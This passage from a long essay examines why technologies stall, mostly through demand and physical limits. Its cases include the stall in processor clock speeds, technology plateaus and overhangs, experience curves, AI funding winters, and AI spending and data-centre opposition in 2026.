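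Supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold, but some electrons have enough energy to get through even when it is off. Designers had to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. Leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold drops by 100 millivolts. It was negligible at early thresholds of around 800 millivolts, but cutting the threshold to 300 millivolts would multiply it by 100,000. By the generation Intel introduced in 2004, leakage was a noticeable part of a chip's total power.

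The spread of electron energies depends on temperature, so better manufacturing cannot remove this kind of leakage, but refrigerating the chip reduces it. The National Research Council judged that the cost of refrigeration would usually far exceed the gains, except perhaps in very large computing centres. Higher clock speeds were therefore possible to some extent, but their cost rose very steeply.

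### Intel changes course

Many people in the industry did not expect the stall. A 2002 New York Times article by Markoff carried the headline *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, recalls that the industry's consensus roadmap predicted 10 GHz for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Semiconductor Engineering mentions predictions of about 30 GHz for 2010.

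In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its next Pentium 4, and a related server chip called Jayhawk. Semiconductor Digest (2004) quoted a spokesperson who said Intel was moving resources to dual-core chips, which put two processors on one piece of silicon. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption and trouble producing high-frequency chips. Cegłowski, who seems to have had Tejas in mind, described a 7 GHz chip that gave off 150 watts. In October Intel also cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 it had publicly promised for early 2005. London (2004), in *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips*, called this the end of a 30-year strategy.

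Demand was changing at the same time. *Change of Pace* (Clark, 2003), published six months before Intel dropped Tejas, described the company's bet on wireless devices and longer battery life. E-Commerce Times' *Intel Puts 4 GHz Processor on Back Burner* (2004) reported that Intel's profits had fallen and its inventories had risen in recent quarters as demand slowed. A Gartner analyst told the outlet that laptop buyers cared about more than speed. But battery life depends on power consumption, so laptop buyers were partly reacting to the same physical problem. Companies running servers on mains power wanted all the performance they could get, and they could not buy a 10 GHz processor either. IBM's fastest server chips reached only a little over 5 GHz. Demand for laptops may have made Intel's decision easier, but it does not explain why processor speeds stalled across the whole industry.

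Adding cores also increased performance with less additional power than speeding up a single core. In Intel's designs from the 486 to the Pentium 4, power consumption grew roughly as performance to the exponent 1.73, for a given manufacturing technology. Doubling one processor's performance therefore took about 3.3 times the power, while adding a second processor took only twice the power.

The second processor helps only if programmers can divide the work. If they can split a share *p* of a task evenly among *n* processors, the task runs

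1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times as fast. With four processors, a task that is half divisible runs 1.6 times as fast, and one that is 99 percent divisible runs 3.9 times as fast. With 1,000 processors, the figures are 2 and 91. Some buyers would still have liked a faster clock, but those with highly divisible work had much less reason to pay for one.

### Paying for more transistors

Semiconductor Engineering compares that Pentium 4 with a desktop processor from about ten years later.

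| | Pentium 4 570J | Core i7-4790K |
|---|---|---|
| Top clock speed | 3.8 GHz | 4.4 GHz |
| Processor cores | 1 | 4 |
| Transistors | 125 million | 1.4 billion |
| Rated power | 115 W | 88 W |

Clock speed rose by 16 percent, while the number of transistors rose elevenfold. Performance has continued to improve since then. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from a standard processor test and finds that scores kept rising between 2017 and 2024.

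In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 version, they measured research by adding up research spending at 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the wages of skilled workers. The increase from 1971 to 2014 ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which research they count. For Intel alone it is about 350-fold, but Intel was tiny in 1971.

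A critic in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal result of constant effort. If the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors per chip as a doubling in 1971. By that measure, researchers had become vastly more productive. The objection is fair, but it concerns how to define "harder". To double the number in two years, a company still had to pay for 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

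With the research effort of 1971 and the productivity of 2014, each doubling would have taken about 36 years. That figure overstates how long doublings would have taken under a fixed research budget, because slower progress would have left easier improvements for later. Sales paid for the increase in research effort. The National Research Council notes that buyers had consistently paid more for speed over 60 years, and that a top system might cost 30 percent more than the next-best but be only 10 percent faster. A technology can keep improving at the same pace even as it becomes harder to improve, if research funding grows fast enough. For clock speed, however, no affordable amount of research removed the leakage problem.

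### Cegłowski's predictions

In a September 2014 talk comparing computers with airliners, Cegłowski said that Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, just as Boeing could make a Mach 3 airliner, but that Intel wouldn't. Intel has not built one, though his claim that it could looks doubtful.

Overclockers, hobbyists who run processors far above their rated speed, provide a useful test because they care very little about cost or practicality. In May 2026, Hofer (2026) reported in *9206 MHz* that a Chinese overclocker known as wytiwx had reached 9,206 MHz, the highest frequency yet measured on a commercially available processor but less than half of 20 GHz. Teams choose the best chip from dozens or even hundreds, according to heise's *Record clock speed*. Wytiwx cooled this one with liquid helium, at about −269°C, and only one core had to reach the speed, for a moment. The result beat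 a record more than two years old by 88 MHz. An earlier record of about 8.8 GHz had stood for roughly a decade before overclockers broke it in 2022, according to SkatterBencher (2024), so the maximum has risen by less than 5 percent since before Cegłowski's talk.

These were ordinary chips, designed for about 6 GHz at most. Danowitz and colleagues say that designers could build processors with shorter clock ticks if they accepted poor energy efficiency, so the record does not prove that 20 GHz is impossible. But Cegłowski's analogy fails because aviation's best evidence was the SR-71, which flew at Mach 3, much faster than airliners, for decades, and nobody has run a comparable processor at 20 GHz.

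He also said that the industry was turning away from very high performance because "most people don't need it". This was a reasonable description of personal computers in 2014. In 2011, the National Research Council had written that these computers sat idle nearly all the time, and that for at least a decade no new program had led large numbers of people to replace their machines. But the prediction was plainly wrong for the industry as a whole, because AI companies have since bought vast numbers of high-performance chips.

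Most people's own devices may still be fast enough for them. Someone can use a chatbot on a slow phone because a data centre does the computing. Cegłowski's mistake was to judge the industry's total demand by what a typical owner needed from a computer or phone. The National Research Council had already distinguished between the two in 2011, when it said there was "no real limit" to the demand for performance in servers and supercomputers. Scientific computing centres were typically more than 90 percent busy, and when their capacity doubled, so did requests for time.

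His low expectations of AI rested partly on a poor comparison. He chose a computer model of a worm with 302 neurons as the state of the art in simulating intelligence. Researchers could make the worm wiggle but could not fully reproduce it. The AI systems that later created so much demand for chips learned from large amounts of data, and their builders did not need to copy an animal's nervous system first.

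Cegłowski's main forecast is that the Internet of 2060 will look recognisably like that of 2014. Only 12 of those 46 years have passed, so the forecast remains untested. People still use email and web pages every day, as he expected, but many now ask a chatbot for things they would once have looked up on a website. He did not define "recognisably", so it is unclear whether this change already counts against his forecast.

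### Who foresaw the new use

Intel predicted more than once what faster processors would be used for. The Intel Technology Journal (2001) expected speech and natural language processing to become pervasive with the Pentium 4. That prediction was right about the kind of use, but about two decades too early. In the month Intel cancelled its Tejas processor, *Intel: Architecturing the Era of Tera* (2004) predicted that future programs would recognise things, search large collections of data for patterns and synthesise new material, and that each task would need trillions of calculations a second. By 2007 Intel was naming artificial intelligence and real-time speech recognition as uses for chips that fast.

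These forecasts would have been hard to act on. Intel needed customers to believe that they would want faster chips, and it had previously promised language processing too early. An investor who believed the 2001 forecast would have been right about the use but could still have lost money waiting. Many of the chips AI companies eventually bought descended from graphics processors, which video game players had paid for during the years when other buyers seemed satisfied. When the National Research Council remarked on the lack of exciting new programs, it named serious gamers as the exception.

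The council made a more useful forecast by not naming a particular use. It pointed out that faster computers had repeatedly made new things possible, often without anyone predicting them, and it saw no reason for this to stop. Computing power is easy to reuse because the same chip can run any program. It can also make a product more reliable, or extend its battery life by compressing the data it sends. Demand for something so general can look satisfied for a decade and then grow quickly when someone finds a new use.

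AI increased the demand for calculations, which chip makers could meet with more transistors working in parallel, but it did little to raise clock speeds. Although far more money went into chips, the clock speed of the fastest personal-computer processors rose only from 3.8 GHz in 2004 to about 6 GHz in 2023, or roughly 2.5 percent a year. This supports the technical explanation, though not conclusively, because most new buyers wanted more calculations in total and had little reason to pay for a faster clock.

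Some of the other technologies also found new uses. Dubai's developers used a very tall tower to raise the value of the district around it, and data centres gave the owners of closed nuclear reactors a reason to restart them. Airliner speed has had fewer chances to find new uses, because its main use is to shorten a journey. Slow aircraft also can't be combined to get a passenger there sooner, the way slow processors can share a calculation. Boom has found customers for its engine core in AI data centres, but they want it to generate electricity and have no use for a supersonic aircraft.

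## What larger samples show about demand and progress

Skyscrapers, supersonic airliners and Moon landings are well-known examples partly because their progress stopped visibly, so they cannot show how common plateaus are or how strongly progress usually depends on buyers. Some researchers have therefore listed plateaus across many technologies. Others have measured what happens to costs and inventions when demand changes for an outside reason, such as a war or an ageing population.

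### Eighteen plateaus

AI Impacts' list of stalled technologies covers eleven measures of performance. Its main author, Jeffrey Heninger, judged by eye where each period of progress and each plateau began and ended. He found 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21. These are some of the plateaus.

| Measure | Progress stopped | Length of plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Longest bridge span | 1937 | 45 years |
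| Fuel efficiency of the average farm tractor | 1940 | At least 30 years |
| Highest altitude reached by a person | 1970 | At least 53 years |
| Land speed record | 1970 | 27 years |
| Brightest artificial light | 1976 | 19 years |
| Bandwidth times distance of optical fibre | 1985 | 5 years |
| Warmest superconductor | 1988 | 27 years |

Eighteen stops in about 460 years of progress is a rate of 4 percent a year. At that rate, a measure that is now rising has about a one in three chance of stalling within ten years.

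This is only a rough starting point for a forecast. Two of the 18 plateaus are periods when particle accelerators kept improving, but more slowly. At least three others were still continuing when the data ended, so the true average is probably more than 21 years. Eight of the eleven measures also come from a search for sudden jumps in technology, and such measures may progress less evenly than most.

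AI Impacts suggests six possible causes of plateaus, from physical limits to regulation, but does not count how many plateaus each explains, so we can't tell how often demand was responsible. Four of the plateaus began between 1939 and 1943, which suggests that the war diverted effort from some of these technologies. But the plateau in artificial light that began in 1943 followed an unusually large jump, so the record may simply have been hard to beat.

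Grace (2020) reports that a search of 37 trends for sudden jumps found ten events that each added more progress than another century of the earlier trend would have brought. One was the launch of the *Great Eastern* in 1858, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few wanted to go, and the ship apparently never filled its holds. Nobody seems to have built a larger ship for 40 years. Like the Empire State Building, the *Great Eastern* was so far beyond what customers would pay for that a long plateau followed.

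Some records depend on demand for something other than the record itself. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace thinks such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload, so it was useful mainly for frightening a city. Technical trouble and a lack of money can delay the same project. A telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for about a month in 1858, and its first lasting replacement came in 1866. A lack of support caused most of the delay, but the last year of it was due to a cable that broke at sea.

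### Catching up after a pause

Progress in a technology may stop for an outside reason while its inputs keep improving. The unused potential that builds up is called an overhang, and some people expect very fast progress once the pause ends. For example, if governments banned AI progress for five years, chips would keep improving, and developers could train much larger systems as soon as the ban ended.

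In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs. The graphs came from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, most of which recorded both cost and output. Heninger counted a pause as an overhang only if it had an outside cause and better inputs drove the recovery.

The closest example was the land speed record. Apart from a new record in 1947, there was little progress between 1939 and 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but stalled again before quite reaching the old trend. The war interrupted record attempts but also produced the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. Heninger notes that few people spent much on the record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

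Progress in optical fibre paused and then quickly returned to its old trend. This looked even more like an overhang, but the cause was technical: the fourth generation of fibre needed three major changes at once, while most generations needed only one. Heninger also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods were improving. He could not find comparable cost data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

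Heninger gives three reasons why overhangs might be rare. Temporary bans tend to stay in place or give way to other rules. In 1975, for example, biologists replaced a moratorium on experiments with recombinant DNA with strict guidelines. A ban drives away investors and skilled workers, and the workers are slower to return. It also reduces demand for the technology's inputs. Very fast cars hardly affected the market for jet engines, but AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so chips would probably improve more slowly during a pause in AI. He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than leap back to its old trend, though he considers a leap plausible.

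Some readers disagreed with Heninger. One asked why his summary was a flat "No" when the land speed record seemed to fit. Another offered the American navy as an example. It built few battleships under the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, then expanded enormously in the Second World War, using aircraft that had improved in the meantime. Heninger found a similar pattern for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The figures were too unreliable to settle the question, and he thought the size of a navy depended mostly on the international situation. A third reader argued that nuclear power already has an overhang of better, unbuilt reactor designs, although the loss of workers and factories would slow any recovery.

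Most of the several hundred graphs could not have shown an overhang, because nothing outside the technology had held it back and then been removed. Only a handful of cases were suitable, so finding one partial example is weak evidence of how common overhangs are. A record can also jump without catching up to its earlier trend. The Burj Khalifa raised the building height record to 828 metres in 2010, but the record would have reached about 6,700 metres by then if heights had kept growing at their rate before 1931.

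### How sales can lower costs

Demand may also affect how quickly a technology improves while people are still buying it. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that the cost of making an aircraft falls in a regular way as a factory builds more of them. This is the experience curve, or Wright's law:

*c* = *aZ*⁻ᵇ,

where *c* is the cost of one unit, *Z* is the total number made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. If *b* is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, which is about what Wright found.

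Suppose a product follows this curve and costs $100 once its maker has produced 1,000 units. The table shows the cost in later years under three patterns of sales.

| Years later | Steady sales of 1,000 a year | Total output doubles every two years | Total output doubles every two years, but sales stop after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $46 | $33 | $33 |
| 20 | $38 | $11 | $33 |
| 30 | $33 | $3.50 | $33 |

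With steady sales, each doubling of total production takes about twice as long as the one before, so the cost levels off even though workers learn as readily as before. If the curve describes cause and effect, weak demand can look like a technical slowdown, and a government could make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. The latter is a common argument for subsidies.

But lower prices also increase sales, so costs can fall as output grows even if experience has no effect. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by the economist William Nordhaus to explain the problem. Suppose general scientific progress lowers a product's cost by 5 percent a year and its makers learn nothing from experience. Buyers purchase 1 percent more for every 1 percent fall in price, and demand grows by another 5 percent a year for other reasons. Output then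 grows by about 10 percent a year, twice as fast as the cost falls. A researcher fitting an experience curve would get a *b* of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that each doubling of output cuts the cost by 29 percent.

Adding a time trend to the analysis often fails to separate the effect of general progress from that of experience. When output grows at a steady percentage rate, total output to date grows at nearly the same rate, so its logarithm rises in almost a straight line, just like the time trend. Researchers then cannot tell from the data whether general progress or experience lowered the cost.

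### Wartime orders

Lafond and colleagues avoided both problems by studying American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, so low prices did not cause the boom in orders. Output also rose and then fell, which made it easier to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. For example, Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

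The estimates come from three sets of data. The table's middle column converts them into the fall in cost for each doubling of total output, after removing the time trend. The last column gives the share of the overall decline in cost that the trend explains.

| Data | Fall per doubling | Share due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle (152 series) | 14% | 33% |
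| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the army | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and outside progress each explain about half of the fall in costs, and *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version, keeps this conclusion. If that is right, the last column of the earlier table is too pessimistic. A product that nobody buys for 20 years would still become cheaper to make, though more slowly than one with growing sales.

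The word "half" makes the estimates sound more certain than they are. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues let each category have its own time trend, although these estimates were too imprecise to rule out their main result. They also had no monthly figures on research or machinery for each product. An earlier study of wartime cargo ships found that new machinery accounted for much of the improvement people had attributed to learning.

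The effect of experience also varied widely between products. Many wartime factories made large numbers of a nearly fixed design, which makes learning easier. American nuclear reactors, whose designs kept changing during construction, became more expensive as companies built more of them.

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2021) examines aircraft production during the war. As military needs shifted, the government ordered more of some types of aircraft and fewer of others, for reasons unrelated to how efficiently each factory worked. Productivity rose by 0.2 percent for every 1 percent increase in demand, so doubling orders would raise it by about 15 percent. According to Ilzetzki, the gains came mainly from plants already short of capacity. Plants with idle capacity could meet demand by using more of it, so they had less need to find better methods.

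### Market size and new drugs

An experience curve describes how a product becomes cheaper, but demand may also affect how many new products people invent. Jacob Schmookler made the classic case for this in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). According to *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004), he found that sales and innovation were correlated and argued that sales were mostly the cause. Two of his chapters are titled "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market." In 1979 Mowery and Rosenberg objected that studies of this kind counted too many things as demand. Causation could also run the other way, because better products attract more buyers.

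Acemoglu and Linn set out a simple model of how market size could affect drug research. Let *π* be the yearly profit from owning the best drug of its kind, *δ* the number of discoveries per dollar of research, *r* the interest rate and *n* the number of new drugs a year. The owner earns *π* until a competitor finds a better drug, so owning the best drug is worth *π*/(*r* + *n*). Companies keep adding research until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which means *δπ*/(*r* + *n*) = 1. The rate of invention is therefore

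*n* = *δπ* − *r*,

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent and *δπ* is 0.15 a year. A new drug then arrives every ten years on average. If the market shrinks by half, *δπ* falls to 0.075 and the average wait rises to 40 years. If it shrinks by half again, research is no longer profitable and invention stops. Making discoveries twice as expensive has the same effect as halving the market, so we can't tell from a record of new drugs alone whether progress slowed because demand fell or because discoveries became harder. In the model, a moderate fall in demand can also stop progress completely if research was only just profitable.

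To measure the effect of demand, Acemoglu and Linn needed markets that had grown or shrunk for reasons unrelated to science. They used the ageing of the American baby boomers, which reduced the market for drugs used mostly by young people and enlarged the market for those used by middle-aged people. They identified the typical ages of each drug's users, calculated how changes in population and income would affect its market, and compared the results with government approvals of new drugs.

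A 1 percent larger potential market led to about 4 percent more new drugs, excluding generics. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the increase was 4 to 6 percent. Another data source suggested that a 1 percent increase in the potential market went with about a 4 percent increase in actual sales, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales. This helps explain effects that would otherwise look implausibly large.

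Companies also seem to have planned ahead. Research on a drug typically begins 10 to 15 years before approval, and approvals of drugs with new ingredients responded most strongly to market size at the time of approval and five years later. Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies anticipated changes in market size 10 to 20 years ahead. Those changes came from population changes, which are unusually easy to predict, so other industries may respond more slowly.

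Government policy can create demand too. Acemoglu and Linn describe Amy Finkelstein's study of policies that made some vaccines more profitable, including a 1991 recommendation that all American infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. Companies responded by starting more clinical trials. Need alone is a weaker incentive. The economist Michael Kremer argues that companies do too little research on malaria because most people who catch it cannot pay much for a cure.

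These findings are good evidence that demand affects the number of new drugs, but the extra drugs may be less useful than the others. Drug companies also already knew how to develop and test new products, so a larger market could quickly attract more research. A larger market would have done less for cancer research in 1971, when nobody knew what caused most cancers.

### Energy prices and patents

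Demand can also change what engineers try to improve. Acemoglu and Linn summarise research by Richard Newell and colleagues on air conditioners sold at Sears, an American department store. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, its price barely changed, but its efficiency improved greatly. Newell and his colleagues attribute the change to higher energy prices. Someone who looked only at efficiency would have seen a plateau before 1980 and missed the progress on cost.

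Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested the effect of energy prices more widely, using American patents from 1970 to 1994. According to an earlier draft by Popp, he sorted the patents into 22 types of technology, half for supplying energy and half for using it. He measured each type's share of all patent applications so a general rise or fall in patenting would not distort the result. He also used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to later inventors.

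Higher energy prices and better existing knowledge both led to more patents. But patenting in most of the 22 groups peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp thinks research had begun to yield less because inventors had already used the easier ideas. Political support for energy research was at its highest then, so a loss of government interest probably doesn't explain the decline. Leaving the quality of existing knowledge out of the analysis made the effect of prices look smaller than it was.

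Popp (2003) concludes in *Lessons From Patents* that higher energy prices should increase research at once, but that the increase may not last. Keeping up the pace would take growing amounts of money, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips. Popp also describes a study by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer in which American industries spent 0.15 percent more on pollution-control research for every 1 percent increase in the cost of controlling pollution, with no effect on patents. The response to demand therefore varies widely, from almost nothing in that case to a proportional increase for new drugs.

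In *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2025) studied how individual inventors of clean electricity technologies responded to the price of natural gas. The shale gas boom allowed a comparison because it made gas persistently cheaper in North America than elsewhere. Most of the response to prices came from inventors who already worked on clean energy. Newcomers accounted for less of it than their usual share of clean-energy patents would suggest. If this holds in other fields, an industry that loses its specialists during a pause will be slow to recover even when buyers return, as Heninger suggested.

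## AI: two losses of funding and the boom of the 2020s

Funders have twice lost faith in AI, in periods that researchers call AI winters. The term comes from a 1984 conference at which two leading researchers warned that enthusiasm was out of control and that pessimism would spread from scientists to the press and then to funders. Histories usually date the first winter to 1974–1980 and the second to 1987–1993.

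### The cuts of the 1970s

Early AI depended on very few sponsors. In the 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded research for the American military, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. The field had no commercial products to attract other money, so its leaders had to promise spectacular results. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do every human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years".

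Machine translation research lost its American funding first, after a government panel criticized it in a 1966 report. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not produced the impact its researchers had promised, and the government stopped supporting AI research at most universities. That year Congress also barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use.

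Disappointing results were only part of the reason for these cuts. The historian Haigh (2023) writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that the council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. Congress made its rule, which applied to every field, because it was worried about the military's influence over universities during the Vietnam War.

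But the technical difficulty was real, because many AI programs searched through possible solutions whose number grew exponentially with the size of the problem. A program that tries every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices needs 2ⁿ steps, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time.

Haigh doubts that the 1970s were a winter at all. The main American society for AI researchers nearly tripled its membership in five years, from 1,241 when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 by mid-1978, or 23 percent a year. This growth suggests that the field had not stopped, but membership is a better measure of interest than of funding, and the famous laboratories that relied on ARPA may have suffered while smaller groups multiplied elsewhere.

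### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from specialists. Many ran on Lisp machines, computers built to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Japan announced a large national project, and the United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion over ten years and was supposed to produce machine intelligence in that time.

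Expert systems were expensive to maintain, and they failed in situations their developers had not foreseen. Manufacturers had sold only about 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988, and by then ordinary workstations could run Lisp for less money. Lisp Machines, Inc., a leading manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1987. Funding for AI fell sharply, and the field remained in a slump for about two decades.

This boom is one of the few cases in which funding returned while the main ideas stayed much the same. It produced some useful programs for narrow tasks but nothing like the machine intelligence its sponsors had planned, even though computers had become much faster since 1973. This result suggests that a lack of money had not been the main obstacle.

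### Money, ideas or computing power

Steady funding might have produced today's AI years earlier. The opposing view is that computers were too slow, and that AI's sponsors did not control how fast computers improved.

AlexNet, a neural network, allows a rough check. It won an image-recognition contest in 2012, which led many researchers to take up neural networks. These networks learn by adjusting millions of numbers to fit examples. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations, and the table shows how long those would take on earlier machines running at full speed.

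| Computer | Year | Calculations per second | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 supercomputer | 1976 | 160 million | 99 years |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 1985 | 1.9 billion | 8 years |
| Two graphics cards for video games | 2012 | 3.2 trillion | 2 days |

No machine runs at full speed all the time, and the actual training took nearly a week. In 1976, matching the two graphics cards would have taken about 20,000 Cray-1s. At around $8 million each, they would have cost $160 billion, or six times as much as Apollo. The cuts of the 1970s therefore can't have delayed this kind of AI by much.

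A lack of computing power explains the second slump less well. The two cards cost about $1,000 together, so the price of a given computing speed had halved about every 16 months since the Cray-1. At that rate, a laboratory with $1 million to spend could have bought the same speed around 1999. Researchers also needed better training methods and more than a million labelled photographs, which were hard to collect before the web. Extra funding could have helped with both. But in both periods most of the money went to programs that manipulated symbols according to rules, so a bigger budget might have just paid for more of that work. The four AI researchers who won early Turing Awards, computer science's highest honour, all favoured that approach.

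The second winter may therefore have delayed the field by some years, though probably not decades. Meanwhile, businesses, scientists and video game players kept buying faster computers. The effect resembled an overhang, even though nobody had banned AI. When researchers found a method that could use the extra computing power, a great deal of it was already available.

### What customers were paying in 2026

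AI companies now have paying customers, unlike the laboratories of the 1970s. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published detailed accounts on 2 November 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public. Its revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% |
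| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year, much more than Anthropic itself had expected. In October 2025 it was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion in 2026, or $26 billion if things went well, according to Inc. Russia (2025).

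Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. It would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches donations. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes.

The largest risk in Anthropic's accounts is the $895 billion it has committed to spend, almost all of it on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, and the company has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026), so the danger comes later. Anthropic owes about $231 billion of the total to Google and Amazon, which are also its investors. Some of the money therefore returns to the companies that invested it, and suppliers who treat these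 contracts as proof of demand are relying on revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn. Power companies likewise ordered reactors that they later cancelled, as airlines did with supersonic aircraft.

Anthropic is one of many buyers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported on 17 November that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta between July and September, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Most of these companies have also raised their spending forecasts for the full year.

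| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October forecasts total at least $720 billion, compared with the $410 billion the four spent in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

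Supply seems to be the tighter limit for now. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had, so it bought $5 billion worth at short notice and much higher prices. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

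More than a billion people now use AI of some kind. OpenAI's ChatGPT already had more than 800 million weekly users in the autumn of 2025. Many AI users pay nothing, so revenue is a better measure of demand than the number of users.

### Users who don't want a data centre

Polls suggest that most Americans oppose having data centres near them, despite the widespread use of AI. In August 2026 a poll for Heatmap News, an energy and climate outlet, found that 75 percent of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier they had been about evenly split, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). An Economist/YouGov poll cited by Goreham (2026), in *Data Centers Are Controversial, But It’s Not Stopping Construction*, found that 61 percent opposed a data centre in their community and 51 percent thought data centres were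 bad for the country.

These polls measure opinion about data centers more than about AI. People object to higher electricity bills, noise, and the use of water and land. These are externalities, like the sonic booms that towns under flight paths opposed. Someone who uses a chatbot at work all day can still oppose the construction of a data center.

Opponents organised quickly. Data Center Watch (2026), which tracks these disputes, counted 833 active groups in 49 states by March, up from 396 at the end of 2025. A data centre needs local permission, so opponents can stop one without winning over Congress. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, the council voted unanimously to stop a small data centre less than two weeks after the plan became public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Opponents failed in Saline, Michigan, where residents voted against a $16 billion data centre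 and construction began a few weeks later, as Fortune (2026) reports.

Estimates of the total effect vary widely. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the highest figure for cancellations. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports a lower count by the firm Relae, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives the value of what appear to be the same projects. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the spring. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives the lowest estimate.

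| Count | Period in 2026 | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Projects blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Projects blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Projects stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | July to September | Projects cancelled after local opposition | $130 billion |
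| Tom's Hardware | Up to October | Projects delayed by local bans | 3 projects, 2.3 gigawatts |

The differences come mostly from what each count includes. Heatmap's total includes projects that developers gave up after an angry meeting, which a study of formal bans would miss. Many bans also cover places where nobody had planned to build. But companies announce far more data centres than they build, so some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway, and a developer turned away by one town can try the next. Heatmap's figure is probably the best guide to how often opponents win, and the low figure is a better guide to how much computing the bans themselves have held up.

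### The elections of November 2026

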